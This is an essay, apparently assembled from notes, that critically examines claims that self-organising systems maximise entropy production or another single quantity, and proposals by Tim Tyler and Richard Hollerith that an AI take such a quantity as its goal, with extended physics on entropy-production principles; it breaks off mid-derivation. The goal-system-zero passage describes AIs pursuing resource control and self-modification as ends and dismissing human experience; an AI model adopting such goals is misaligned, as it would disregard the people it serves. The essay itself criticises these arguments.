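# What self-organising systems optimise, and whether an AI could take it as its utility function

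## Nature's supposed utility function and the case for giving it to an AI

A self-organising system is one whose large-scale pattern arises from interactions among its parts, not from an outside designer. Flames, storms, living cells and ecosystems are examples. Some physicists, biologists and independent writers have proposed that all such systems, left to themselves, maximise or minimise a single quantity. Candidates include the rate at which the system creates entropy, the number of its descendants, the accuracy of its predictions and the range of futures it keeps open. A few of these writers conclude that an artificial intelligence should have the same quantity as its goal.

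Much of the vocabulary comes from a thought experiment in biology. *God's Utility Function* (Dawkins, 1995), an article adapted from Richard Dawkins's book *River Out of Eden*, asks readers to imagine that a Divine Engineer made living creatures, and to reverse-engineer the creatures to work out what he was trying to maximise. An archaeologist who dug up a slide rule might notice that it is handy for buttering bread, but its sliding middle and logarithmic scales make sense only if someone built it to multiply. In the same way, a cheetah's teeth, claws and leg muscles suggest that the Engineer wanted gazelles to die, while a gazelle's body suggests that he wanted cheetahs to starve.

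Dawkins's answer, DNA survival, removes the contradiction. DNA survives in cheetahs by helping them kill gazelles, and in gazelles by helping them escape. The answer also explains features that look wasteful, such as the singing of a male wren that, one student of wrens claimed, sang itself to death, and the massive trunks of forest trees. If every tree stayed short, they would all get just as much sunlight as they do now without needing such trunks. But any tree slightly taller than its neighbours would get more sunlight, so trees evolve to be taller.

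Dawkins used "utility function" loosely, for "that which is maximized", and did not suppose that genes want anything. He wrote that you can ask what a bicycle's mudguard is for, but you have no right to assume that the same question about a boulder or the universe deserves an answer. His answer for living things, DNA survival, sets a different target for every stretch of DNA, since nothing in the cheetah's genes promotes the survival of the gazelle's. Anyone who wanted to give an AI this utility function would first have to specify whose DNA. Biologists also dispute whether natural selection maximises anything at all.

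### Entropy, free energy and the other terms

The rival answer, entropy production, needs some physics.

Some traffic jams are a familiar example of self-organisation. On a crowded motorway, one driver brakes a little, the driver behind brakes a little more, and a jam forms and travels backwards along the road without anyone planning it or any obstacle causing it.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a thing's parts would look the same from outside. If W is the number of those arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is a constant of nature and ln is the natural logarithm. Random jostling spreads a drop of milk through a cup of coffee because there are vastly more ways for the milk to be spread out than to sit in one drop. For the same reason, nobody sees the milk gather into a drop again. This is an example of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the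 total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from fluctuations too small to notice. John Tooby, in an essay on Edge (2023), describes the law as the recognition that physical systems tend to move toward more probable states.

Living things stay orderly without breaking this law because they are not isolated. An article in Scientific American on the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's account of life gives the example of a plant, which absorbs concentrated energy as sunlight, uses it to build sugars and gives off infrared light, a much less concentrated form of energy. The plant keeps its structure while the total entropy of the plant and its surroundings rises.

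Free energy, in the thermodynamic sense, is the part of a system's energy that can do work. For a system at constant temperature T and volume, it is F = U − TS, where U is the total energy and S is the entropy. A charged phone battery has plenty of free energy. Once the battery is flat, the energy still exists as slight warmth in the room, but it can no longer run the phone.

Entropy production is the rate at which irreversible processes create entropy, measured in watts per kelvin. If a room at 20 °C (293 K) leaks 100 watts of heat to a street at 0 °C (273 K), the leak creates entropy at a rate of 100/273 − 100/293, or about 0.025 watts per kelvin. Thicker insulation or a colder room would lower this rate.

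A dissipative structure is a pattern that lasts only while energy or matter flows through it. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape for hours as wax and oxygen flow in and hot gas flows out, but it vanishes if a jar cuts off its oxygen.

The last term comes from economics and decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent's choices can be described as maximising the expected value of that number. Suppose a commuter rates a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a dry walk carrying one at 8 and a soaking at 0. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 7 and taking it has a value of 8, so she takes it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions can be described in this way. This usage is narrower than Dawkins's because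 it requires an agent that makes choices.

### Tyler's answer

Tim Tyler's *God's Utility Function* takes its title and question from Dawkins but rejects his answer. Tyler writes about artificial life and the origin of life on his own websites, and the essay is the transcript of a video. He refers to *Bright Light*, his 2002 essay on the same subject. The transcript is undated, but its page lists books from as late as 2013, so it took its present form in that year or later.

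In his view, living things maximise entropy production, an idea he credits to a 1922 paper by Alfred Lotka. Organisms seek out sources of order, metabolise them, use the power to grow and reproduce, and excrete degraded waste. His main example is tropical rainforests, "expert energy degraders" whose trees grow tall to reach the sun's energy first and degrade it faster. He argues that human technology continues this process, and that engineers at ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, are building a way to turn order into entropy even faster.

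Tyler then extends the claim beyond biology. Flames give rise to more flames and crystal seeds to more crystal seeds, which he regards as a primitive kind of reproduction. Living systems differ in that they reliably pass on a great deal of complex information. His main examples in *Meteorology*, a page of *Bright Light*, are turbulent fluids and the Earth's climate, and he relies there on a review by the climate physicist Hisashi Ozawa. He considers such systems only a beginning. To dissipate energy properly, he writes, you need life that actively looks for sources of it, and preferably intelligent life, since intelligence leads to the technologies for finding and using them. The same quantity is therefore supposed to account for both a whirlpool and a power station, and he calls it a "genuine universal utility function".

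The examples are weaker than they look. Tyler and Dawkins both use trees, for instance. If Dawkins is right that a uniformly short forest would catch exactly the same sunlight, then the forest's height doesn't increase the rate at which it degrades sunlight, and entropy production can't explain the height. Tyler could reply that each tree maximises its own share. But then the quantity being maximised belongs to individual trees competing with one another, and his explanation starts to look the same as Dawkins's.

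Tyler also claims that life makes the Earth more like a black body (a perfect absorber of light) than the Moon is. In fact, the Moon absorbs a larger share of the sunlight that strikes it. It reflects only about a tenth, while the Earth reflects about three tenths, mostly from clouds. The Earth does give off its heat at a lower temperature than the Moon's daylit side, which creates more entropy per joule, but air, oceans and a faster spin account for much of that difference. Crystals are an awkward example too, because a crystal creates entropy while it grows but can then keep its pattern in a sealed jar without creating any more.

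The proposed mechanism has a larger gap. Tyler takes from the physicist Roderick Dewar the idea that high-entropy states are more common than low-entropy ones, so a system that changes at random will probably move into one. This roughly explains why entropy rises, but it doesn't show that entropy rises as fast as it can. Coffee in a thermos and coffee in an open cup both obey the second law, but the coffee in the thermos cools far more slowly.

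### The argument in four premises

Tyler does not number his steps. Put together with a companion essay on AI, they come to this:

1. Self-organising systems behave as if they maximised something.
2. It is the same thing for all of them.
3. Where a system seems to maximise two quantities, one of the two is the true maximand.
4. An AI whose goals depart from that maximand will be at a disadvantage, or in error.

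Dawkins would accept the first premise for organisms but reject it for flames, because the question of a flame's purpose may have no answer. The second premise is a question for physics and biology, and each candidate quantity needs its own evidence.

Tyler moves quickest on the third. He appeals to von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem as a reason to look for a single quantity being maximised behind DNA survival and entropy production. But the theorem guarantees only that some function describes an agent's preferences if they are consistent, and that function could be a weighted sum of copies made and entropy produced. Tyler mentions combining the two but passes over it because entropy production "explains roughly the same things" as DNA survival and a whole lot more besides. This is an argument from generality and doesn't rely on the theorem. A more general principle can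 also explain less about particular cases, as gravity applies to both cheetahs and boulders but doesn't explain why only cheetahs have claws. Tyler's account makes genetics an implementation detail, but we need the genetic account to make sense of a wren singing itself to death.

The fourth premise contains two claims about an AI with other goals. The first, that it would be at a disadvantage, is a prediction about what happens when unlike systems compete. The second, that it would be in error, is a value judgement that doesn't follow from the first three premises. Someone could accept that every system in nature speeds up the production of entropy and still see no reason to contribute.

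Tyler's *Handicapped Superintelligence* (undated) makes the competitive case, arguing that almost any departure from God's utility function is likely to be a weakness if the AI ever meets a rival without that weakness. Tyler grants that people could build intelligent machines with practically any utility function they liked, and that there are reasons to expect arbitrary goals to be fairly stable over time. Nick Bostrom defends much the same view in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where his orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The concession matters because if entropy production were a utility function as universal as gravity, no one could build a machine that departed from it, and there would be nothing to recommend. Tyler's advice makes sense only if the supposed law has exceptions, or if it governs the long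 run and not each system.

Tyler also concedes that Dewar's mechanism is "totally blind to the future", while organisms lay down fat, build reservoirs, charge batteries and use their brains to anticipate shortages. He handles this by treating Dewar's principle as the special case for systems without brains. But a bear that fattens itself for the winter is holding back entropy production now to have more of it later, or perhaps only to survive until spring. Maximising the present rate of entropy production requires different behaviour from maximising the total over a century. Tyler gives no time horizon, and an engineer would need one to build the target into a machine.

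Tyler also acknowledges competing principles. Ilya Prigogine's theorem of minimum entropy production sounds like the opposite of Tyler's thesis, but he relies on Dewar's claim that the theorem is a special case. The principle of least action, from which physicists derive the equations of motion of many systems, doesn't involve entropy. Tyler thinks it needs reconciling with his own principle and leaves the job "for another day".

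### Goal System Zero

Tyler cites one ally by name, Richard Hollerith, who proposed what he called goal system zero. Hollerith explained it in blog comments of about 2009, many of them replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. His argument started from agents and their plans and did not mention entropy. In his example, one agent wants as many novel experiences as possible to occur in its region of space, and another wants as many gold atoms as possible. Both will start with the same steps. Each will secure electricity and whatever else it runs on, and gain control over its own intelligence, probably by learning to rewrite its source code. Each will look for other optimising processes nearby, learn their goals and strength, and bargain with them where a fight would leave both worse off. Each will also check and extend its picture of the world, including whether the laws of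 physics hold ten billion light years away.

Such moves are instrumental goals, things sought because they help to attain other goals. Hollerith proposes that everyone should pursue them as ends in themselves, doing their best to make the space, time, matter and energy under their control better at supplying itself, at governing its own intelligence, and so on down the list. Under this goal, the capability has no purpose beyond itself.

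Yudkowsky had written of a future in which the question of what is fun would shape a billion galaxies. Hollerith objected to this more than to almost anything else Yudkowsky had recently written. He thought that squandering potential was the greatest evil, and that galaxies devoted to fun would be squandered just as surely as galaxies devoted to pain. In his view, human experience matters because it helps to predict how useful humans will be. Once engineered intelligences have replaced humans, he saw no need to care what those intelligences feel, or whether they feel anything.

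Hollerith defended the goal with Occam's razor rather than the more obvious argument that nearly every agent already has a use for the things on his list. High instrumental value, he wrote, is not a good reason to assign intrinsic value. He applied the razor, the preference for simpler beliefs when all else is equal, to beliefs about what is good. Since no evidence counts for or against such beliefs, he reasoned, they should not grow more complicated as an agent learns. It is hard to see why the razor should apply to these beliefs. Scientists favour simple theories largely because needless complications tend to fail when new evidence comes in, and Hollerith holds that no evidence bears on beliefs about what is good. Simplicity also doesn't single out his list, since wanting gold atoms is simpler.

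Another commenter objected that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to avoid being made to follow goal system zero. Hollerith correctly answered that the same is true of nearly every goal, including Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want after fuller reflection.

In a comment addressed to Yudkowsky, Salamon and Rayhawk, who posted from a shared account, guessed that Hollerith was partly looking for a goal that wasn't arbitrary. Tyler's goal of entropy production has the same appeal, since it would come from physics and no person would have to choose it.

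## When a quantity counts as an optimisation target

An AI could take its goal from physics only if nature really optimises something. People use "optimises" in at least four senses, and Tyler's argument switches between them.

A quantity can rise without being an optimisation target. A car's odometer reading only goes up, but that doesn't explain the driver's route or predict where the car will be tomorrow.

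You learn more from a Lyapunov function, which is a function of a system's state that never increases as the system evolves (or never decreases, with the sign reversed). One example is the mechanical energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. Friction reduces this energy until the marble stops, so a marble at rest at the bottom won't climb the side by itself. But this doesn't show how long the marble takes to settle. Filling the bowl with honey would change the marble's path and speed, but its energy would still decrease.

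An extremum principle predicts where a system ends up. A chain hung between two nails swings for a while and then settles into a curve. Of all the curves that a chain of that length could form between those nails, this one has the lowest centre of gravity, so you can calculate it without following the swings. The principle predicts nothing without constraints, which here are the length of the chain and the positions of the nails.

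An agent's choices depend on its expectations as well as its utility function. The commuter who took her umbrella when the chance of rain was 30% would leave it at home if the chance were 10%, even though she likes dry walks and dislikes getting soaked just as much. The curve of the hanging chain, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's expectations.

The second law of thermodynamics makes the negative of an isolated system's entropy a Lyapunov function. The maximum entropy production principle, a disputed extremum principle, holds that driven systems settle into the state, or take the path, that produces entropy fastest under their constraints. Tyler calls entropy production a utility function and uses a theorem about agents to argue that there should be only one such function.

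### The expected utility theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences among lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of a dry walk and a 30% chance of a soaking. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and pL + (1 − p)N for a gamble that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. In its usual modern form, the theorem has four axioms:

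- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p greater than 0 and up to 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides never reverses a preference.

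If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M. Any other function that represents these preferences in this way has the form au + b, where a is positive, so u is unique up to its scale and zero point.

In the commuter's ratings of 10, 8 and 0, the 8 means she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a gamble with an 80% chance of walking dry without it and a 20% chance of getting soaked. If you double all three ratings and add 5, they become 25, 21 and 5. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home now scores 19 and taking it scores 21, so she still takes it.

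Tyler appeals to the theorem but overlooks that it assumes an agent that ranks lotteries, which a flame doesn't do. Animals come closer, since biologists can offer a bird a choice between a steady food supply and a variable one. But they couldn't use the theorem to determine whether the bird's choices serve its descendants or the production of entropy.

Suppose each bacterium in a flask creates two units of entropy for every copy it makes of itself. "Maximises copies" and "maximises entropy" then describe the same behaviour, because one function is twice the other, and the theorem gives no reason to call either the true one. To tell them apart, you would need a case where entropy and copies don't rise together. Some chemicals, called uncouplers, make cells burn fuel faster while depriving them of the energy they need to grow. If bacteria sought out uncouplers, that would be evidence that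 they maximise entropy. *E. coli* has a pump that expels some of them, which looks like evidence for copies instead. A defender of entropy production could reply that a healthy colony will degrade more sugar over the coming week than a poisoned one, so expelling the uncouplers also produces more entropy over that period. Choosing between the two descriptions therefore depends on experiments and the choice of time horizon, not on the theorem.

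Tyler applies the theorem again to the principle of least action, which compares whole paths of a physical system and involves no lotteries either.

If a utility function doesn't need an agent with preferences, almost anything can have one. Falling objects, for example, would have a utility function that values being near large masses. When a critic made this comparison, Tyler replied that falling is itself a manifestation of maximum entropy production, so by Occam's razor there is no need for a separate preference for large masses. The physics in this reply seems wrong to me, because it would hold only if objects needed friction to fall, and they don't.

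A comet speeds up as it falls towards the Sun, swings round and climbs away again, creating hardly any entropy through friction. A stone stays on the ground after it lands because the impact turns its kinetic energy into heat, but this conversion to heat doesn't explain why the stone fell.

Waddington (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Objective Functions*, defends a more cautious version of the single target, in which reward, prediction, fitness and control all serve the objective of using up all the free energy in the universe. But Waddington calls this objective an "explanatory fiction" and denies that falling rocks or, strictly speaking, people have goals. The fiction is meant to make the other objectives easier to understand.

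### Why some maximised quantity always exists

It is easy to find a function that a system maximises. Suppose a man pours his coffee into a flowerpot and walks backwards to work. If we give that exact sequence of events a score of 1 and every other sequence a score of 0, the man has achieved the highest possible score. A similar function would give a rock the highest score for sitting still. This is the triviality objection. You can't write such a function until you know what the system did, so it predicts nothing.

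The task is harder if the function must depend only on the system's present state, not its history. Then a system that goes from A to B to C and back to A can't raise its score at every step, because A would have to score higher than itself. But a suitable function still nearly always exists.

Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every continuous flow on a compact metric space has a complete Lyapunov function. A flow is a rule that determines, from any state, the system's state at every earlier and later time. In ordinary space, a region is compact if it is bounded and includes its edge.

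Conley's function, V, falls steadily except at recurrent states. A state is recurrent, in his sense, if you can leave it along the flow and return with occasional nudges, however small the nudges must be and however long you must wait between them. Two recurrent states belong to the same part of the recurrent set if you can travel from each to the other in this way. V is constant on each part and takes different values on different parts, and its values on recurrent states never fill an interval.

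Take two variables, x and y, which might be the amounts by which two chemicals exceed their average concentrations in a reaction that oscillates:

dx/dt = x − y − x(x² + y²)

dy/dt = x + y − y(x² + y²)

The equations are simpler in terms of the distance r from the centre and the angle θ:

dr/dt = r(1 − r²)

dθ/dt = 1

On the disc where r is at most 1, every state except the centre either lies on the outer circle or spirals out towards it, and states on the circle go round it forever. A complete Lyapunov function for this system is V = (1 − r²)². Its rate of change is −4r²(1 − r²)², which is negative everywhere except at the centre and on the circle. If the system starts at r = 0.1, V starts at about 0.98 and falls to 0.25 after 2.3 units of time, when r is about 0.71. After 5 units, V is about 0.00002.

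From then on, V is almost no help. It is zero all the way round the circle, so it doesn't determine which way the system circulates, or how fast. Changing dθ/dt from 1 to −3 makes the system go round three times as fast in the opposite direction, and changing it to 0 makes the system stop when it reaches the circle, but the same V works in all three cases. If the circle represented a heartbeat, V would be the same for a normal, a racing and a stopped heart.

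V isn't the only choice, either, because 1 − r² also falls along every spiral and stays constant on the circle. Conley's theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but it doesn't single out one as the true maximand.

Tyler's second premise, that all self-organising systems maximise the same thing, has to mean more than that a single function covers every system. You could write such a function by combining one for flames, another for storms and a third for forests into a formula that applies whichever one fits the system.

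### What makes the claim substantial

The quantity should be simple, meaning that its description is much shorter than a list of everything the systems do. Entropy production meets this requirement, but the combined formula for flames, storms and forests does not. The quantity also has to rule out some outcomes, because a function that gives every outcome the same score is even simpler, and every system maximises it.

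So someone has to fix the quantity, the constraints and the time horizon, and predict the result before looking at it, as you can with the chain. Tyler has claimed that ecosystems ultimately leave no free energy behind, to the best of their ability. A critic objected that grazing animals keep much of the world's grassland cropped, which reduces photosynthesis in the short term. Tyler replied that herbivores took life underground, where plants can't live, and led to oil drilling and international flights. Even if they did, nobody could have predicted air travel by applying the principle to grazing animals. If "ability" covers whatever stops an ecosystem from using more energy, no ecosystem could count against the claim.

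Waddington's version has the same weakness. By its standard, using free energy faster is good, but so is using it sustainably, since that allows more use in total. A society could therefore justify either burning its fuel now or saving it. Waddington concludes that slowing AI progress is probably the better long-term strategy, while the accelerationists the essay criticises draw the opposite conclusion from similar physics.

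Two more tests come from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimising system as a closed physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, into a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. When a team builds a house, the system contains the builders as well as the bricks. The builders can start with the materials in many arrangements, and if a storm knocks down a wall, they rebuild it.

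Many systems fail the test of robustness to disturbance. If you push a satellite, it moves into a different orbit and doesn't return to the old one. If you alter a number in the memory of a running computer program, most programs carry on with the wrong number. The chemical example passes in one respect and fails in another. If you push it off the circle towards the centre, it spirals back, but if you push it a quarter of a lap ahead, it stays that far ahead for ever.

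The other test is the size of the target relative to the basin. You can measure this by counting how many times you must halve the basin to reach the size of the target. In the chemical example, the states within 0.01 of the circle make up about 2% of the disc's area, so it takes between five and six halvings.

Entropy does badly on this test because maximum entropy, if we call it a target, is about the easiest one to reach. When milk has spread through a cup of coffee, the cup has reached that target, but so would nearly every other possible arrangement of the milk and coffee.

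But the same way of counting causes a problem for Flint's definition. In classical mechanics, Liouville's theorem shows that a set of microscopic states of a closed system keeps the same volume as the system evolves, so a large basin can't shrink into a smaller target if you count every molecule. As the builders work, the number of possible brick arrangements falls, but heat from muscles and engines increases the number of possible molecular arrangements. The finished house is a small target only if you describe the system by its bricks and leave out the molecules of air. That is a sensible way to describe a house, but it means that whether something counts as an optimiser depends partly on which variables you choose.

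### Water running downhill

In *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one commenter struggled to find a definition of optimisation that included human minds, evolution and the chess computer Deep Blue but excluded water running down a hill. A reply proposed treating optimisation as a hypothesis. Water would provide evidence of optimising if it avoided local minimums and steered itself to the lowest place on Earth. It doesn't do this, since rain can stay in a mountain hollow even though the sea is lower. But natural selection gets stuck in similar ways, so this test would exclude evolution too.

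Tyler defended the opposite view in *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, a LessWrong thread from 2010 or later. The opening post asked whether markets are a separate kind of optimisation process, alongside evolution and intelligence. Tyler answered that the whole world is an optimisation process, including water flowing downhill. When the commenter shadow asked what the water optimises, Tyler replied, "In a word, entropy."

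Tyler argued that gravity alone can't explain why water flows downhill. The laws governing individual molecules work equally well in reverse, so they allow water to flow uphill. But heat in the riverbed would have to concentrate and push the water up the slope, which is possible but extremely unlikely. Tyler is right that statistics explain why the water settles at the bottom.

Shadow objected that a steady rise in a quantity isn't enough to show that a system is optimising it. A country's GDP may rise every year, but that doesn't mean the country is optimising GDP. In an optimisation problem, someone states the objective first and then looks for the best solution. Shadow said Tyler was watching what happened and assigning an objective afterwards.

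Another commenter, Perplexed, agreed with shadow about water but thought it could be reasonable to infer an objective from behaviour. Biologists infer fitness from the number of surviving offspring, and economists infer preferences from people's choices. Biologists avoid circular reasoning by using the fitness of earlier generations to predict that of the present one. Perplexed also allowed that shadow's criticism might not apply to Tyler's examples. This was fair, since a physicist can calculate the entropy of water and its surroundings without first watching which way the water flows.

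Perplexed argued that water lacks retargetability, meaning that you can't give the process a different goal without changing its mechanism. If you change an environment, natural selection takes a population in a new direction by the same mechanism. If you train a person to have different tastes, the person makes different choices by the same kind of reasoning. It is harder to imagine giving water a new "downhill". However, Perplexed allowed that a table of rolling iron balls with magnets underneath might be an optimisation process if you could tune where the balls came to rest.

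Tyler replied that water can do the same, since it can carry out gradient descent (repeatedly stepping downhill) on any function of one or two variables. He thought more dimensions would not be much harder in principle. He also complained that retargetability seemed to be Perplexed's own requirement and asked for a reference.

Tyler's first reply is good. You could carve the graph of a function in clay, pour water over it and see where the water collects. To minimise a different function, you would carve a different surface, and gravity and friction would work as before. Perplexed retargets natural selection by changing the environment, so it seems fair to let Tyler change the clay.

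But the reply also weakens Tyler's larger thesis. Entropy rises on every clay surface, but where the puddle forms depends on the carving. If you knew only that water "maximises entropy", you couldn't predict where it would collect. The information that makes the process useful for solving problems is in the constraints, which his universal quantity leaves out.

Flint's post contains a stricter version of retargetability, which requires that a very small physical change be enough to give the system a new target. Altering a few bits in a robot's memory may make it carry a vase to a different place, whereas making a ball settle in a different place generally requires reshaping the valley. Natural selection falls in between, since a little antibiotic can redirect the evolution of a whole colony of bacteria. An AI would be one of the clearest cases of a retargetable system. If the same machinery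 could pursue either entropy production or stamp collecting, its designers can't learn which of the two it ought to pursue by studying the machinery.

Tyler also wrote in the thread that the second law gives only a steady increase in entropy, while the idea of maximising entropy "constrains expectations a lot more". The second law is enough to predict that the water will end up lower than it started, but a maximum principle would have to predict more, such as whether the water runs smoothly or becomes turbulent. As evidence for the stronger principle, Tyler referred shadow to two papers by Dewar, from 2003 and 2005.

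## Entropy production, its theorems and its failed proofs

Tyler's theoretical case for a maximum depends on those two papers by Dewar. A system is in a steady state when its large-scale properties stay constant while energy or matter flows through it. Since the nineteenth century, physicists have tried to predict steady states from the rate at which they dissipate energy. Several attempts before Dewar's produced a minimum instead of a maximum.

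### Flows and forces

When a warm room leaks heat to a cold street, the entropy production is a flow multiplied by a force. The flow, J, is the 100 watts of heat. The force, X, is the difference between the inverse temperatures, 1/273 − 1/293. If several things flow at once, you add up the products:

σ = J₁X₁ + J₂X₂ + …

For an electric current, the force is the voltage divided by the temperature.

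Entropy production differs from entropy. The wall of the room produces entropy all night, but its own entropy stays the same because the heat carries more entropy out than it brings in. The second law requires only that entropy production, σ, is not negative.

### The least heat and the most heat

Near equilibrium, where the forces are weak, flows are roughly proportional to forces. One force can also drive more than one flow. In a metal bar with one hot end, for example, the temperature difference can drive an electric current as well as a flow of heat. With two flows, the laws are:

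J₁ = L₁₁X₁ + L₁₂X₂

J₂ = L₂₁X₁ + L₂₂X₂

In 1931, the chemist Lars Onsager showed that L₁₂ = L₂₁ in ordinary cases like this one. This means that, in suitable units, a temperature difference drives charge exactly as effectively as a voltage drives heat.

Prigogine's theorem of minimum entropy production, from the 1940s, relies on this symmetry. Suppose you keep the ends of the bar at two fixed temperatures, which fixes X₁, but attach no wires. Charge builds up at the ends until the resulting voltage stops the current. Meanwhile, the entropy production is

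σ = L₁₁X₁² + 2L₁₂X₁X₂ + L₂₂X₂²

The slope of σ with respect to X₂ is 2(L₁₂X₁ + L₂₂X₂), which equals 2J₂. It is zero exactly when the current J₂ stops, and the steady state has the lowest σ. The proof works only if flows are proportional to forces, the coefficients stay constant and L₁₂ equals L₂₁.

Rupe and Crutchfield (2023), in *On Principles of Emergent Organization*, trace the first principle of this kind to Gustav Kirchhoff's work on electrical networks in 1848. Suppose 3 amps reach a junction and divide between a 1-ohm resistor and a 2-ohm resistor, both at the same temperature. If I amps go through the 1-ohm resistor, the heat in watts is

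I² + 2(3 − I)² = 6 + 3(I − 2)²

This is lowest when I = 2. The real current does split into 2 amps and 1 amp, dissipating 6 watts. An even split would dissipate 6.75 watts, and sending everything through the 2-ohm resistor would dissipate 18.

The theorem requires the resistors to be at the same temperature because it concerns entropy, not heat. If the 1-ohm resistor is at 300 K and the 2-ohm resistor is at 600 K, an even split of the current creates the least entropy. But the current still divides into 2 amps and 1 amp, because both resistors must have the same voltage across them.

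The same 6 watts can also be a maximum. Suppose you fix the voltage at 2 volts instead of the current at 3 amps, and compare every pair of currents for which the heat in the resistors equals the power from the battery, including pairs that break Ohm's law. With 2 amps in the 1-ohm resistor and none in the other, heat and power are both 4 watts. With none in the 1-ohm resistor and 1 amp in the other, both are 2 watts. The heat is greatest, at 6 watts, with 2 amps in the 1-ohm resistor and 1 amp in the other.

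Hans Ziegler, a Swiss specialist in mechanics, developed a principle of maximum entropy production from the 1950s. He proposed that, for fixed forces, the real flows produce the most entropy of all the flows whose dissipation matches the entropy production. *Entropy Production and Morphological Transitions in Nonequilibrium Processes* (2010), a dissertation summary, derives the second law from this principle. A system with no flows would produce no entropy, so the maximum can't be less than zero.

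Onsager's principle of least dissipation also gives a maximum if you fix the forces. In the circuit, you maximise the battery's power minus half the heat the currents would generate, this time without requiring that power and heat match. The answer is again 2 amps and 1 amp.

So the minimum and the maximum don't contradict each other, because they compare the real currents with different alternatives. The alternatives for the minimum obey Ohm's law in each resistor but have different voltages across the two. Those for the maximum have equal voltages but break Ohm's law. Polettini (2013) describes the difference in general terms in *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime*. Ziegler's principle determines how flows respond to forces when the steady state is given, while Prigogine's determines the steady state when that response is given.

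Tyler relied on Dewar's claim that Prigogine's theorem is a special case of a maximum principle. Rupe and Crutchfield give this some support, noting that Prigogine's principle follows from Onsager's with extra restrictions. But it doesn't help Tyler much, because the circuit moves towards lower entropy production even though Ziegler's principle is true of it. If the 3 amps start out evenly divided, the circuit settles into the 2-and-1 split and its heat falls from 6.75 watts to 6.

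### Far from equilibrium

Flames, storms and living things are mostly far from equilibrium, where neither principle is reliable.

Prigogine's minimum entropy production theorem fails even for heat conduction in a plain rod. If the rod's conductivity is constant, its steady temperature falls linearly from the hot end to the cold end. Rupe and Crutchfield calculate that entropy production is lowest for an exponential profile instead. With ends at 400 K and 300 K, that profile would put the midpoint at about 346 K rather than 350 K. The theorem requires a constant coefficient, which the rod would have only if its conductivity fell with the square of the temperature. The error shrinks as the two ends approach the same temperature.

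*A soluble model of a Non-Equilibrium Steady State* (Kapustin, 2024) finds a similar limit in a model of electrical conduction. A charged particle moves over weak random bumps, subject to friction and random kicks from its surroundings. To first order in the electric field, minimising entropy production gives the right distribution of the particle's momentum. At second order, many distributions satisfy the principle equally well. The field heats the particle by an amount that depends on how well the surroundings carry the heat away, which the principle does not include.

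Ziegler's principle fails for two unconnected water pipes, one with smooth flow and one with turbulent flow. The pressure loss is proportional to the flow in the smooth pipe and to the square of the flow in the turbulent one. In units where a flow of 1 causes a pressure loss of 1 in either pipe, applying the principle to each pipe separately at that flow gives the correct loss of 1, but applying it to both together gives 0.8 for the smooth pipe and 1.2 for the turbulent one. Polettini uses such a pair of pipes to show that the principle can't be a general law, because it makes the pressure loss in one pipe depend on an unconnected pipe. He also found a violation in a system with only three states.

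Prigogine did not expect his minimum theorem to explain patterns far from equilibrium. A layer of fluid heated gently from below conducts the heat and stays still, but above a critical temperature difference it starts to circulate in regular cells. Prigogine and Paul Glansdorff proposed to predict such changes from "excess entropy production", which they calculated from small disturbances to the flows and forces. A steady state would be stable if this quantity was positive and unstable if it was negative. In effect, they claimed to have found a Lyapunov function for systems arbitrarily far from equilibrium.

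Rupe and Crutchfield say this theory of dissipative structures failed. In letters to a journal, Joel Keizer and Ronald Fox gave examples in which the criterion contradicted the standard stability calculation. Prigogine's group replied at first, but Rupe and Crutchfield report that no one has rebutted Fox's last counterexample. The latest version of Prigogine's textbook with Dilip Kondepudi makes the weaker claim that the criterion is a necessary but not sufficient condition for instability.

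Rupe and Crutchfield also object to the way the theory adds up the entropy of each small volume of fluid. The sum is correct only if the volumes are independent, but in a convection cell they move together. This objection seems weaker than the counterexamples, because once you know the pattern of flow, the molecules in distant parts of the fluid are nearly independent, so the error is probably tiny.

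Convection cells are still dissipative structures in the ordinary sense, since they vanish without a flow of heat. But physicists can predict them without entropy production, by using the equations for the fluid's motion and temperature to calculate whether a small disturbance grows or dies away.

### Dewar's 2003 derivation

Dewar hoped to derive a maximum that would hold far from equilibrium too. He used a method of inference from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who recommended choosing the probabilities that fit the few facts you know about a system and are otherwise as spread out as possible. Information entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures this spread. If you know only that a die has six faces, the method gives each face a probability of 1/6. If you then learn that its average roll is 4.5, it shifts the probabilities smoothly towards the six.

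In 2003, Dewar, in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, applied the method to paths. A path is a complete history of what every molecule in a system does over some period of time, τ. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Dewar imposes three constraints. The probabilities of all the paths add up to 1, the average densities of energy and matter at the start have given values, and so do the average flows across the system's boundary.
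2. He spreads the probabilities as widely as these constraints allow. Using the conservation of energy and matter, he finds that a path's probability is proportional to an exponential. One part of the exponent depends on the path's two ends. The other part is τσ/2k, where σ is the path's average entropy production and k is the constant in S = k ln W.
3. If you run a path backwards, its σ changes sign. Each path is therefore exp(τσ/k) times as probable as its reverse. This leads to the fluctuation theorem, which gives the odds that a system will briefly run against the second law.
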